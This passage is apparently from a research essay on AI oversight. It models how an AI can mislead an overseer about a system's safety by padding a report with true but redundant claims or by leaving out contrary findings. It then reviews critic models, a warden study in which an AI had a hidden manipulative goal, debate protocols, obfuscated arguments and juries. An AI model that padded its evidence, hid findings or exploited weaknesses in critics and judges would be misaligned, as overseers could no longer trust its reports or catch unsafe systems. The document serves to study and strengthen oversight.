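Removing one claim at a time, or *leave-one-out*, compares the whole report with the report minus that claim:

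leave-one-out value = log LR(whole report) − log LR(report without the claim)

Each copy of a repeated claim looks worthless because the other copy is still there. In the padded safety report, all five statements would score zero, because each is implied by the others. Passing the day-long trial implies the other four statements, and two of those, that the system took no prohibited action in the morning and none in the afternoon, together imply the pass. A critic that deleted every claim with a score of zero would delete all the evidence and return the overseer to 50%.

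This failure also occurs in practice. In *Shapley Context Pruning*, a paper on shortening the text a language model has to read, Chen, Hou and colleagues (2026) found that leave-one-out gave duplicated supporting sentences scores near zero. *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes the same drop in scores when every AI agent in a team has an identical clone.

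The critic can avoid the problem by adding claims one at a time and scoring each given only the claims before it. If it starts with the passed trial, that claim gets its full ratio of 3 and the other four get 1. If it starts with the morning and afternoon statements, those two share the credit and the passed trial looks redundant. The total is 3 in both cases, but the order changes which flags the overseer sees.

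The order of claims can also make a critic discard the better of two overlapping claims, which *MORSE* (2026) calls "information preemption". Suppose a strong claim has a ratio of 3, made up of one finding worth 2.5 and an independent one worth 1.2, while a weaker claim contains only the first finding. If the weaker claim comes first, the critic credits it with the full 2.5 and the strong claim with only the remaining 1.2. A critic that deletes anything below 1.25 would then delete the strong claim and leave the overseer at 71% instead of 75%. *MORSE* recommends putting stronger evidence first. The critic should set this order itself, because the AI that wrote the report could place partial versions of its best evidence at the top.

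Even when a critic scores claims in a good order, its scores can mislead if some claims are only useful together. For example, the name of a test may be useless to the overseer until another sentence explains what the test covers. If the critic scores the name first and deletes it, the explanation loses its value too.

A claim's *Shapley value* is the value it adds, averaged over every possible order of the claims. The measure comes from game theory, where it divides a joint gain among the players who produced it. It assigns credit fairly, but it is a poor way to find repeats because duplicates share the credit equally. *Quantifying Model Uniqueness in Heterogeneous AI Ecosystems* (2026) proves that each of two identical contributors gets half the credit, even though either one is fully redundant given the other. *Breaking Winner-Takes-All* (2026) proves the equal split for any number of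 duplicates. With twenty copies, each would get a twentieth of the credit, and a critic that deletes claims below a fixed cutoff might delete them all.

Shapley values also take a lot of computation. The exact value requires scoring every subset of claims, so Chen and colleagues sample random sequences instead. They used 50 samples for about ten sentences and recommend more. For values between 0 and 1, their error formula guarantees only that estimates from 50 samples will be within about 0.49 of the truth with 95% probability, before counting any error in the scoring model. Actual errors are usually much smaller than this bound. They report that leave-one-out can be faster and more accurate on their benchmarks because it involves no random sampling, but those benchmarks contain few duplicates.

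Other methods use the text itself. *TopoCompress* (2026) selects passages one at a time and penalises any that resemble a passage it has already selected. That would catch a paraphrase, but it might also penalise two independent tests that the report describes in similar words. Jiang and colleagues check whether one claim implies another, which is closer to the definition of a redundant item. But their check compares claims in pairs, so it can miss a claim that follows only from two others together. For example, "this patch passed" follows from "every patch in the batch passed" and "this patch was in the batch" together.

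*Less is More for RAG* (2026) scores each passage by how much it reduces a model's uncertainty about the answer. An overseer's critic should not use this score, because good contrary evidence often increases uncertainty. A finding that lowers the overseer's confidence from 75% back to 50% would get a negative score, so the critic would remove the fact the overseer most needed.

A critic could instead ask a language model how expected each claim would be, given the earlier claims, if the system were safe and if it were unsafe. *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) uses this approach in forecasting, with ratings from 0 to 10 under each hypothesis. Asking directly for the logarithm of the likelihood ratio worked worse, because the model gave inflated values that often had the wrong sign. The forecasting system also hides its current probability from the model that rates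 new evidence, which keeps that probability from influencing the ratings.

Few real repeats are as clear-cut as the four in the example. Two tests may share some of their data, or two reviewers may have read the same summary. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (2026) gives the standard formula for reports with normally distributed errors of equal size:

number of independent reports they are worth = k / [1 + (k − 1)ρ]

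Here k is the number of reports and ρ is the correlation between their errors. Four reports with a correlation of 0.5 provide as much evidence as 1.6 independent ones. Counting all four as independent overstates the evidence, but deleting three loses more than a third of it. A critic that can only mark claims as "new" or "repeat" will either overstate or understate the evidence in such cases.

### Annotating, collapsing and deleting

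A critic that *annotates* labels the weak claims and leaves the report intact. The overseer loses no information and can overrule a mistaken label, but has more to read and must discount the labelled claims. In the worked example, partial discounting is enough. If the labels lead the overseer to count each repeat as 1.2 instead of 1.5, the overseer ends at 86.2%, which is still too high but below the 90% needed for approval.

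*Deleting* flagged claims prevents the overseer from counting them, but also from correcting the critic's mistakes. Chen and colleagues measured how much accuracy a language model loses when a filter deletes about half of its source text. The loss depended heavily on the task. On one set of questions, the share that GPT-5.4 answered exactly right fell only from 79.1% to 77.4%. On a harder set, it fell from 53.3% to 46.6% even with their best variant.

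*Collapsing* is a compromise in which the critic folds repeats into the claim they depend on. The overseer would read "passed the day-long trial (four further statements follow from this)" and could expand the note to see them. The repeats then don't make the evidence look stronger than it is, and the overseer can still open any statement the critic flagged by mistake. Collapsing is probably the best default for repeats. For claims that are merely weak, a label seems safer, because there is no stronger claim to fold them into.

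Some evidence from model overseers favours shorter reports. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) tested how a record of the steps behind a piece of work affects models that audit it. Compared with no record, a detailed one reduced the share of flawed work that the auditors missed from 1.4% to 0%, but raised the share of correct work that they rejected from 39% to 60%. The record made these models reject more work, whereas explanations made the models in the Lukassen study approve more. Shortening a report may therefore reduce wrong rejections by some overseers and wrong approvals by others. Linking each piece of evidence to the option it described cut false alarms by up to 32 points, so the way a report organises its evidence matters as well as the amount.

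### The worked example with a critic

The next table shows a critic's effect on the padded report and on an honest one with three independent findings, each with a ratio of 3. The overseer ignores whatever the critic flags.

| Report | Critic's flags | Overseer's odds | Overseer's belief | Correct belief |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Padded | None | 15.2 to 1 | 93.8% | 75% |
| Padded | Two of the four repeats | 6.75 to 1 | 87.1% | 75% |
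| Padded | Three of the four repeats | 4.5 to 1 | 81.8% | 75% |
| Padded | All four repeats | 3 to 1 | 75.0% | 75% |
| Honest | None | 27 to 1 | 96.4% | 96.4% |
| Honest | One real finding | 9 to 1 | 90.0% | 96.4% |
| Honest | Two real findings | 3 to 1 | 75.0% | 96.4% |

An imperfect critic can still prevent a wrong approval. In this example, catching two of the four repeats is enough, although the overseer remains overconfident by 12 points. A critic that catches a fixed share of repeats offers only limited protection, because the AI could add more of them.

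A false flag on the honest report lowers justified confidence by 6.4 points, leaving the overseer exactly at the threshold. False flags are more likely to block approval of reports with less evidence. Suppose a critic wrongly flags each real finding 10% of the time, independently. It would block approval of the three-finding report only if it made at least two mistakes, which has a probability of 2.8%. An honest report with two independent findings would be blocked by a single mistake, and the probability of at least one is 19%.

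### Critique models and their false alarms

In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues at OpenAI found that model-written critiques helped people notice flaws in summaries that they would otherwise have missed. In 2024, OpenAI introduced CriticGPT, a model for finding bugs in code. It also reported bugs that did not exist, though people working with it reported fewer of these than the model did alone.

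False alarms remain common in newer systems, though rates vary widely. *ACT as Human* (2025) used models to find labeling errors in image and text datasets, and the models wrongly flagged roughly 5–15% of each dataset. *ReplayRCA* (2026) tested models that supervise AI agents and can step in when a run seems to be going wrong. On 25 runs that would have succeeded anyway, Gemini 3.8 Flash intervened twice and GPT-6 Luna eight times. These interventions did no measurable harm on average, presumably because the agent could continue its task. A false flag would do more harm if it made an overseer reject sound work.

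The best supervisors in that test included DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, a small open-weight model, so a useful critic need not be as capable as the best available model. But a weak critic can also make results worse. *The Critic Can Hurt* (2026) studied this problem in automated searches for good machine-learning models, and found that a detector trained on the feedback of two critics could recognise harmful feedback from a third, with an average AUC of 0.988. Harmful feedback is relatively easy to identify in these searches because each piece of feedback is followed by a measurable result, whereas an overseer approving a system for deployment may not learn for months whether the critic was right.

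*Weak Critics Make Strong Learners* (2026) likewise filters a weak critic's comments, keeping a comment only if it is relevant and leads a stronger model to the correct answer. This works in training, where the correct answers are available, but an overseer who needs a critic doesn't have them.

### The warden study

The best evidence on how a critic affects people's decisions comes from *LLM Wardens* (Wachowiak, Blain and colleagues), a preregistered experiment in May 2026. In it, 120 people made four decisions, each after a conversation with an AI. They chose which of two candidates to hire, how much access to their files to give a coding assistant, which business strategy to present to a board, and which of three funds to invest in. In two of the four conversations, chosen at random, the AI had a hidden goal, such as getting the person to hire the weaker candidate.

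Some participants also had a "warden", a second model that read the conversation and could warn them privately. The warden could not block the manipulative AI's messages or see its private reasoning. The manipulative AI was Gemini 3 Flash, and the warden was the weaker Gemini 2.5 Flash.

The manipulative AI got the decision it wanted 65.4% of the time without a warden and 30.4% with one. The reduction was 45 percentage points for the investment, 39 for file access and 38 for the board pitch. The 19-point reduction for the hiring decision was not statistically significant.

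The warden also reduced good decisions in conversations with an honest AI, by an average of 8.6 points. In the hiring task, it too often misclassified discussion of the candidates' trade-offs as steering. In the investment task, it flagged the honest AI's focus on expected returns as possible manipulation, which reinforced some people's worry about the worst case. The results were less clear in the other two tasks. People who refused an honest request for folder access often offered specific files instead, and in the board pitch the warden moved people toward the better choice.

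If all bad decisions are equally harmful, the study's averages imply that such a warden would do more harm than good when fewer than about one in five conversations were manipulative, because it would cause more bad decisions than it prevented. This figure is rough, since the study was too small to measure the effect on honest conversations precisely, but it shows why an 8.6-point harm matters for an overseer whose AI is usually honest.

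Wachowiak and colleagues also ran 16,212 simulated conversations in which language models took the human role. Wardens cut the manipulative AI's success rate from 34.7% to 12.3%, but also cut good decisions with an honest AI by 14.8 percentage points. Wardens no more capable than the model they protected did nearly as well as wardens that matched the manipulator, which succeeded 13.5% of the time against the weaker wardens and 10.8% against the stronger ones. Instructing the decision-maker to be sceptical also worked well, though several wardens did better, so general caution may explain part of the benefit.

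The study tested manipulation in general, not padding with true statements. The manipulative AI could make false claims, and the warden's instructions were to look for pressure tactics, inconsistencies and suspicious claims. A calm list of true but redundant statements would have given it little reason to intervene. The study also measured people's decisions but not their confidence in them, so it cannot show whether the warden reduced overconfidence.

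### Shared blind spots

A critic is less useful if it makes the same mistakes as the AI that wrote the report. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that when two models both get a question wrong, they tend to choose the same wrong answer. This was more common among more accurate models and among models that shared a developer or architecture. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) also found that models' mistakes become more similar as the models become more capable.

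Agreement between a report and a critic is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between two independent opinions. The problem may be worse when the overseer is also a model. According to *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, models more readily adopt a wrong answer from another source if they already found it plausible. Three related models could thus reinforce a mistake that each was already likely to make.

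A separate critic is still better than asking the AI to check itself. *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) found that models often fail to correct mistakes in their own output that they correct in someone else's text, with an average "blind spot" of 64.5%. But the gain from a separate critic is modest in some tasks. In *ACT as Human*, the best outside critic raised 4% fewer false alarms than GPT-4o's self-criticism on one image dataset and 13% fewer on another.

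Shared blind spots probably matter less for catching obvious padding than for catching hidden dependence between pieces of evidence. A critic needs no special expertise to see that avoiding prohibited actions all day already includes avoiding them in the morning. But it would need access to the data or the test records to discover that two apparently separate tests used the same faulty data. *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026) concludes that a model judge's performance depends more on how it is connected to the task than on which judge is used. Giving the critic the test logs may therefore help more than replacing it with a stronger model.

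A critic with access to the logs could also find a contrary result that the AI had left out. Without them, it might accept the report simply because its statements are true. *What if Deception Cannot be Detected?* (2025) found that a model judging whether texts were deceptive focused more on factual correctness than on the writer's intent, so it often accepted deceptive texts as truthful when their facts were sound. The AI's training could make this worse if it learned to write padding that its critic misses.

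### Reassuring critiques and warnings that backfire

A critic's own text can also inflate the overseer's confidence. Suppose an honest report contains only the passed trial, which justifies 75% confidence that the system is safe. The critic finds no repeats, so the overseer learns that the report is not padded. If the AI pads its reports equally often for safe and unsafe systems, this adds no evidence about safety, and the overseer's confidence should stay at 75%. An overseer who counts "the critic found no problems" as evidence of safety and multiplies the odds by 1.5 ends at 81.8%.

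Careful wording could help, for example "no repeated claims found; this does not assess whether the system is safe". People may give a critic's opinion a lot of weight, since participants in the warden study rated their trust in the warden at 3.9 out of 5. But reducing critiques to a bare warning can make them less effective. In Wachowiak and colleagues' simulations, the manipulative AI succeeded 23 points less often when wardens explained their concerns than when they could only send a fixed alert. The researchers have not yet tested this difference with people.

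Warnings might also make a report seem more honest. Todkar (2026) argues in *The Transparency Trap* that some people trust an AI more when it shows disclaimers, because they see them as a sign of self-awareness. In the study, 52 people read short passages of advice about finance, medicine or AI and gave 378 sets of ratings. The passages had either no disclaimer or one in small text, in bold or in a banner.

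The design cannot establish that disclaimers backfire, because the paper compares trust between topics such as medicine and finance, but not between passages with and without a disclaimer. The claim about increased trust rests on participants' written comments. Participants also rated how much the disclaimer had influenced them, and the differences between placements were not significant. Those who had seen no disclaimer rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.40 for the bold version, so the question probably did not measure influence. The study also could not detect overconfidence, because it did not measure accuracy.

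The possibility still deserves a proper test, ideally with specific flags instead of general disclaimers. A disclaimer that AI "may be inaccurate" applies equally to good and bad reports, whereas a flag such as "this claim repeats the previous one" lets the overseer discount that claim. The warden study is better evidence about specific warnings, and people in that study did change their decisions.

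### Accepting only on passed checks

Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, propose a stricter design in which the report's persuasiveness doesn't count. The overseer accepts a claim only after it has passed enough checks, and a check counts only if there is a known limit on how often a false claim could pass it, however the AI answers. The overseer sets the standard of acceptance in advance and rejects the claim if any check fails or time runs out.

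Suppose an AI claims that multiplying two large matrices A and B gives C. The overseer picks a random list r of zeros and ones and compares A(Br) with Cr, which takes much less work than repeating the full multiplication. A wrong answer passes this check at most half the time, so its chance of passing five checks with fresh random lists is at most 1 in 32. Padding the evidence by repeating a check with the same list doesn't lower that chance.

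More checks protect against false claims but give true ones more chances to fail, because the AI may answer badly or the overseer may make a mistake. If both perform correctly 98% of the time in each round, a true claim has at least a 90% chance of surviving five rounds but is guaranteed only a 56% chance of surviving 29. An overseer could need 29 rounds if each check is weak. For example, if a conference schedule breaks one of its ten requirements, checking a requirement at random finds the problem only a tenth of the time. Reducing the chance of missing it below 5% would take 29 random checks, so checking all ten requirements would be quicker.

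Breaking a review into small checks doesn't guarantee that people will perform them well. Zhang and colleagues cite experiments from 2020 in which each judge saw one step of an argument. The judges flagged some invalid arguments, but they disagreed widely about individual steps, and their combined verdict was unreliable. Their own study used simulations in which a second language model, rather than a person, acted as the overseer. The answers this model accepted without revision were more accurate than the rest for some pairs of models but not for others.

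In the worked example, an overseer could require each system to pass two independent trials like the original one. Of 100 safe and 100 unsafe systems, 81 safe and 9 unsafe ones would pass both, whereas the overseer approved 90 safe and 30 unsafe ones based on the padded reports. The stricter rule would prevent 21 wrong approvals, but it would require a second trial and reject 9 more safe systems.

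But the 30% pass rate for unsafe systems is an average, and Zhang and colleagues' guarantee needs an error limit that holds for every false claim. Some unsafe systems might pass every trial, for example because they behave well whenever they are tested. Anyone can list and check the requirements for a matrix product or a schedule, but nobody has a comparable list for whether an AI system is safe to deploy. An overseer who followed the rule strictly would also have to ignore useful evidence with no known error limit, such as an expert's argument that the trial missed an important danger.

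## How a debate opponent changes what the overseer sees

A critic has no stake in what the overseer decides. In a *debate*, a second AI argues for an opposing answer and wins if the overseer prefers it. This gives the second AI a reason to look for whatever the first left out or overstated, but also to overstate its own case.

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed debate as a way for people to supervise AI systems whose work is too complex to judge directly. Two agents each answer a question, then take turns making short statements, up to a limit. A human judge then picks the agent that gave the most true, useful information. One agent's gain is the other's loss, so each benefits from exposing flaws in the other's case.

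"AI safety via debate" gives the example of a question about where to go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali, which sounds warmer. Alice objects that the traveller's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The exchange continues until one agent has nothing left to say that would change the judge's mind. The judge hears only one line of argument, but if both agents argue as well as possible, the result of that line is evidence about all the lines they didn't pursue. A single game of Go between two strong players is similarly evidence about which of them is better.

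In theory, this lets a judge settle questions far beyond their own ability. Suppose Alice states how many primes are in a huge range, while the judge can only check whether a single number is prime. Alice also has to give the count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong, the count for at least one half must be wrong too, and Bob picks out a wrong one. They split that half in the same way, and so on, until one number is left for the judge to check. This takes about 20 steps for a range of a million numbers.

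The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say only experiments can show whether this is true in a given setting. If it is, they hope each agent's best strategy will be to tell the truth as convincingly as possible.

### When neither side lies

If an AI pads its report with true statements, an opponent has no lie to refute, so the claim about lies could be correct and still not protect the overseer.

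If debate deterred lying, the choice of true statements would matter more. In the original proposal, judges automatically vote against a debater caught lying. Michael, Mahdi and colleagues (2023) point out in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* that optimal debaters would therefore never lie if lies really are easier to refute. They would compete only through which truths they told and how they told them. Holland, Zhu and Xue (2026) note more generally in *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* that accurate claims and a correct verdict don't determine what else a debater's choice of claims conveys.

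Irving and colleagues tested a simple debate in which lying about the evidence was impossible. Two programs saw a handwritten digit. The honest program argued for the correct digit, and the dishonest one argued for a false digit. They took turns revealing pixels to a judge, an image classifier that could not see the rest of the picture. With six random pixels, the judge identified 59.4% of the digits. When the programs chose the six pixels, three each, the honest one won on 88.9% of the images. In those debates, the dishonest program had to name its false digit at the start, so the honest one could choose pixels that counted against it. Without that rule, the honest program won 74.4% of the time.

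The dishonest program did best when it passed a 5 off as an 8 or a 4 as a 9, probably because the programs could reveal only lit pixels. The honest program could have disproved an 8 by revealing a dark pixel where an 8 would have a line, but the rules didn't allow it. An opponent that cannot present the decisive kind of evidence may lose even when everything both sides reveal is true.

### Supplying evidence and exposing redundancy

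An opponent can correct a truthful but misleading report by supplying evidence it omits or by showing that several of its items are really the same item.

In the omission variant of the worked example, the AI pads its report with repeats and leaves out a contrary finding, which raises the overseer's belief to 93.8% when the correct belief is 50%. If an opponent supplied the contrary finding but didn't mention the repeats, the overseer's belief would fall only to 83.5%. It would fall to 50% only if the opponent also showed that the four statements follow from the passed trial.

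An opponent that only supplies evidence could fail if there is more padding. With six repeats instead of four, the overseer would still be 91.9% confident after hearing the contrary finding, which is enough for approval.

An opponent can supply the contrary finding only if it has information from outside the report. Irving and colleagues assume that both debaters are equally well informed, and even suggest letting each one read the other's internal activations from earlier turns. An opponent that sees only the report could still point out the repeats, but the overseer would then have to reduce the weight they had already given the evidence, which may be harder for people than taking in a new fact.

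An opponent who wants to win may still not make both corrections. Supplying the contrary finding divides the overseer's odds by 3, while exposing all four repeats divides them by about 5.1. An opponent with time for only one point would do better to expose the repeats, which would leave the overseer 75% confident and unaware of the contrary finding.

Padding would be easier to attack if the AI had to say how much each item adds. Irving and colleagues suggest something similar for arguments that combine many weak pieces of evidence: debaters would state their confidence in each point, and an opponent could attack a weak point only if the other side had overstated it. An AI that claimed a ratio of 1.5 for "no prohibited action in the morning", given that the system had passed the whole trial, would be making a false claim. The opponent could refute it like any other, provided the judge could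 follow the reasoning. Irving and colleagues warn that people often find probabilistic arguments hard to judge.

### Debates that can only reveal true features

Kovařík and Carey (2019), in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?*, analysed a model in which debaters can only reveal facts. In this *feature debate*, the world is a list of features, and the question has a true answer between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. For a yes-or-no question, 1 means yes and 0 means no. Both debaters know every feature. Each names an answer, and then they take turns revealing one feature at a time until each has revealed N. The judge updates their belief correctly on every feature revealed, and the debater whose answer is closer to the judge's final belief wins. The measure of failure is

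debate error = |true answer − winning answer|

The error is zero when the answer depends on at most N features, because either debater can then reveal all of them alone, even if the other wastes its turns.

The error can also be small when many features matter, as long as a few matter much more than the rest. Kovařík and Carey study a case in which each feature can affect the answer at most half as much as the one before it, and each argument reveals only one binary digit of a feature. If the features together can change the answer by at most L and each debater makes N arguments, the error is at most L/2^⌊√N⌋, where ⌊√N⌋ is the square root of N rounded down. With 16 arguments each, the error is at most a sixteenth of L.

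Debate can fail badly, however, if the answer depends on even one more feature than a debater can reveal. Suppose a system has three switches, each equally likely to be on or off, and is safe if an odd number of them are on. All three are on, so the system is safe, but each debater may reveal only two facts.

| Switches revealed | The system is safe if | Judge's belief that it is safe |
|---|---|---|
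| None | One or all three are on | 50% |
| First is on | The other two match | 50% |
| First and second are on | The third is on | 50% |
| All three are on | (settled) | 100% |

An honest debater can reveal two of the three relevant switches, while its opponent uses both of its turns on irrelevant facts. Without the third switch, the judge stays at 50%, so a debater who answers "50%" beats one who correctly answers "100%". Both debaters therefore do best by answering 50%, which gives a debate error of 0.5.

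A question can also be unfair to one side. Suppose a system is safe only if it meets all ten requirements on a list, and the judge initially thinks it has an even chance of meeting each one. The system meets them all, but the honest debater has only five turns. After the debater has shown that the system meets five requirements, the judge thinks the chance that it is safe is only 1/32, or about 3%. The opponent doesn't need evidence against the system, because it can win by not mentioning the other five requirements.

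The judge in the three-switch case is at least suitably unsure, but when switches are rarely on, the judge can become confident and keep changing their mind. Suppose there are ten switches, each on 1% of the time, and the system is again safe if an odd number are on. The judge starts with a 9% belief that the system is safe. If the debaters then reveal three switches that are on, one at a time, that belief jumps to 92%, falls to 7% and rises to 93%. The judge is confident each time, and the verdict depends on when the debate stops. Finding this many switches on should be rare if the judge's assumptions about the switches are right.

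Kovařík and Carey suggest checking for this problem by holding the debate again with the speakers in the opposite order. If the result changes a lot, the debate is probably far from the truth. But this check would miss the three-switch failure, because the judge ends at 50% whoever speaks first.

This model covers omission but not double counting. Its judge understands how the features are related, so a fact that follows from earlier ones would not change the judge's belief. The rules also forbid revealing the same feature twice. Kovařík and Carey note that in a real debate, a designer could automatically ban repeating the same string of words, but somebody would have to recognise a rephrased point. The padding in the worked example consists of rephrased points.

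### When both sides pad

If both debaters pad, their efforts may seem to cancel out, but this happens only when the real evidence is evenly balanced. Suppose one finding with a ratio of 3 favours approval and another with a ratio of 1/1.5 counts against it. The correct odds are 2 to 1, or 67%. If each debater gets the judge to count its finding k times, the odds become

(3 / 1.5)^k = 2^k

Counting each finding twice raises the judge's confidence to 80%, and counting each four times raises it to 94%. The judge favors the right side but is far too confident. Two debaters who are equally good at padding could therefore make the judge overconfident, even if both sides are heard fairly.

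The remedy is for each debater to point out the other's repeats. One short explanation can remove several repeats at once, so padding would be a poor use of a debater's turns if the opponent could reliably expose it. It is less clear what to do if the debaters disagree about which items are repeats. Kovařík and Carey consider a second debate on whether a debater is arguing fairly, but they warn that this question might be harder to judge than the original one.

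### False doubt from an opponent with no real case

An opponent can also mislead the overseer about a good report. Suppose an honest report of three independent trials justifies odds of 27 to 1 that the system is safe, or 96.4%. The opponent has to argue against approval but has no evidence that the system is unsafe, so it points out that one of the trials lasted only a day, that it didn't cover every dangerous action, and that some unsafe systems have passed it. All three remarks are true, but the 30% pass rate for unsafe systems already reflects them, so each has a likelihood ratio of 1. If the overseer instead gives each remark a likelihood ratio of 1/1.5, the odds fall to 8 to 1, or 88.9%, and the overseer withholds approval from a system that met the standard.

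Kovařík and Carey describe a related stalling tactic. The opponent reveals a rare problem that would change the answer, and the other debater must use a turn to reveal an equally rare fact that resolves it. For example, the opponent might reveal a gap in the test log, and the AI would have to reply that a backup log covers the missing hours. Both statements are true, and together they leave the balance of evidence unchanged, but the judge would be misled if the debate ended before the reply. The opponent could stall for longer by raising several such problems, or one that takes several turns to explain.

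Some objections are false. *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) reports that fabricated objections were very rare on one benchmark and more common on programming problems. The other debater can at least refute an invented bug, while it can only explain why a true but redundant doubt adds nothing.

One reply is that an opponent shouldn't have to oppose a sound answer. In Irving and colleagues' design, the agents choose their answers and may both choose the same one, so an agent that finds no fault with a report can agree with it. In feature debate, too, two debaters who name the same probability have nothing to disagree about. An AI that has to argue for a fixed side can't agree in this way. But allowing agreement has a drawback, because an overseer may want a guaranteed opponent for exactly those reports that look sound.

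### Obfuscated arguments and prover-estimator debate

In the debate about prime numbers, Bob can always identify a false count because he can count the primes himself. He loses this advantage against an *obfuscated argument*, which has so many steps that neither debater can tell which one is wrong. Beth Barnes and Paul Christiano described the problem in 2020, after running experiments in which people debated physics questions.

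Suppose Alice gives an argument with 100 steps and exactly one is wrong. Bob may know the conclusion is false, but if he challenges a step at random, the judge will find it sound 99 times out of 100. Michael and colleagues note that the original approach allowed a judge to take one debater's failure to refute the other as reliable proof. A judge who did so here would accept a false conclusion.

Redundancy can be just as hard to expose. Suppose an AI reports 200 test results whose errors are slightly correlated because the tests share some data and equipment. If the correlation between any two errors is 0.05, the results are equivalent to about 18 independent ones by the standard formula used above for overlapping reports. The opponent could show that two of the tests overlap, but the judge would reasonably regard that overlap as minor. To show the full effect, the opponent would have to get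 the judge to accept a statistical argument about all 200.

The forum post *quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments 2* explains that later work on debate has tried to let an honest debater win without needing more computation than a dishonest one. *Avoiding obfuscation with prover-estimator debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras, 2025) proposes a procedure in which one AI, the prover, breaks its claim into smaller claims. The other AI, the estimator, gives a probability for each smaller claim instead of having to find the false one. The prover then picks a smaller claim and says whether the estimator's probability for it is too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim.

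In the 100-step argument, the estimator could give each step a 99% chance of being right. If the steps are independent and the conclusion needs all of them, the conclusion has only a 37% chance of following. The prover cannot easily dispute any one estimate, because it doesn't know where the mistake is either. A judge who checked the steps separately would feel 99% sure about each one without noticing how weakly that supports the whole argument.

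The guarantee depends on a stability condition, which requires roughly that the outcome not depend on very small changes in the probabilities. A long chain of necessary steps can violate it. In a chain of 100 steps, raising the estimate for each step from 99% to 99.9% raises the chance that all of them hold from 37% to 90%. An honest AI would therefore need to find a more stable argument for its conclusion, and some true conclusions may not have one.

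The procedure addresses a computational problem, so it doesn't directly correct a judge who counts evidence twice. Its estimates could still help with padding if each statement's probability were conditioned on the earlier statements. Given that the system had passed the day-long trial, the estimator would put the probability of "no prohibited action in the morning" at 100%, showing that the statement adds no new evidence.

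### Systematic judge errors and juries

Even a debate that brings out every relevant fact can end in a wrong verdict if the judge weighs the facts badly. Random mistakes favour neither side on average, but a debater can exploit a systematic mistake such as double counting. Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026), in *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, found that rhetoric aimed at judges' biases moved verdicts toward the side using it, whether or not that side was right.

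Irving and colleagues suggested in 2018 that a majority vote of several judges might be better than a single judge. Konstantinos Voudouris and colleagues developed the argument for juries in a 2026 paper on "judge hacking", where debaters exploit judges' biases. Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) write in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* that Voudouris and colleagues show that systematic errors could let dishonest debaters win, and argue on theoretical grounds that diverse juries could reduce this risk.

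A jury helps only if most of its members avoid the mistake and their errors are reasonably independent. Suppose nine jurors read the padded safety report, and those who count the repeats vote to approve the system. The table shows how often the majority would wrongly approve it.

| Chance that a juror counts the repeats | Jurors' errors | Chance that the majority wrongly approves |
|---|---|---|
| One in three | Independent | 14% |
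| One in three | All the same | 33% |
| Two in three | Independent | 86% |

If most people count repeated evidence more than once, adding jurors makes the verdict worse. Choosing jurors from different professions or countries wouldn't help unless it brought in more people who discount overlapping evidence.

It is also difficult to make AI jurors independent. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reports that errors were highly correlated within juries of copies of one model, and that mixing model families did not make the errors independent. Carro and colleagues found that when most AI judges on a panel shared a false belief, majority voting preserved the error, and that discussion improved accuracy only on diverse panels.

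Giving more weight to confident jurors could backfire in this example. Jurors who count the repeats would be 93.8% sure that the system is safe, while those who ignore them would be 75% sure. The vote would then favour the jurors misled by the padding, unless the jury first corrected for how reliable each member's confidence was.

A jury that is right in most debates may still be easy to exploit, because a debater can look for claims it gets wrong. According to Carro and colleagues, this is why Voudouris and colleagues argue that a jury must be reliable even on the worst claims a debater could find, which is a much stricter requirement than good average accuracy.

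## What debate experiments found about accuracy and confidence

Experiments on debate usually compare it with *consultancy*, in which a single AI argues for one answer before the judge. The consultant may argue for the right answer or the wrong one, so consultancy shows what happens when an overseer hears only one side. Most of these experiments report judges' accuracy, and only a few also report their confidence. None of the experiments below involved training an AI model to debate.

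### People who read a debate or questioned a consultant

An October 2026 study by Carro and colleagues is the most useful for judging overconfidence, because it measured people's accuracy and confidence before and after they heard the arguments. Each of its 507 participants chose between a true and a false statement about a little-known development in science or technology. In one pair, about supersonic passenger flight in the 1970s, the true statement was that the United States banned such flights and so constrained an existing market. The false one was that it funded exploratory research and then gave up.

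Participants picked a statement, rated their confidence from 0 to 100, then either read a debate or questioned a consultant, and answered again. Other participants took part in group discussions or answered a different final question. Claude Opus 4.5 played all the debaters and consultants. The two debaters each had three turns of at most 100 words. The consultant had three turns with the same limit while answering the participant's questions. The study also tested AI judges, of which only Claude Sonnet 4 went through both procedures; the others judged only debates. The last column of the table subtracts accuracy from mean confidence.

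| Judge and procedure | Accuracy, before and after | Mean confidence, before and after | Overconfidence, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 people, consultancy | 51.25% → 48.75% | 57.4 → 73.4 | +6.2 → +24.6 |
| 92 people, debate | 41.3% → 57.6% | 58.2 → 67.9 | +16.9 → +10.3 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, consultancy | 84.4% → 76.6% | 85.1 → 81.5 | +0.7 → +4.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4, debate | 85.3% → 78.9% | 86.0 → 84.7 | +0.8 → +5.7 |
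| GPT-5.2, debate | 84.8% → 90.4% | 87.2 → 87.1 | +2.4 → −3.3 |

Debate improved people's accuracy by 16 percentage points (p = 0.028, after correction for multiple tests), while consultancy made no significant difference. Confidence rose by 10 points after debate and 16 after consultancy. Consultancy therefore inflated people's confidence, whereas debate reduced their overconfidence by about 7 points, because their accuracy rose more than their confidence did.

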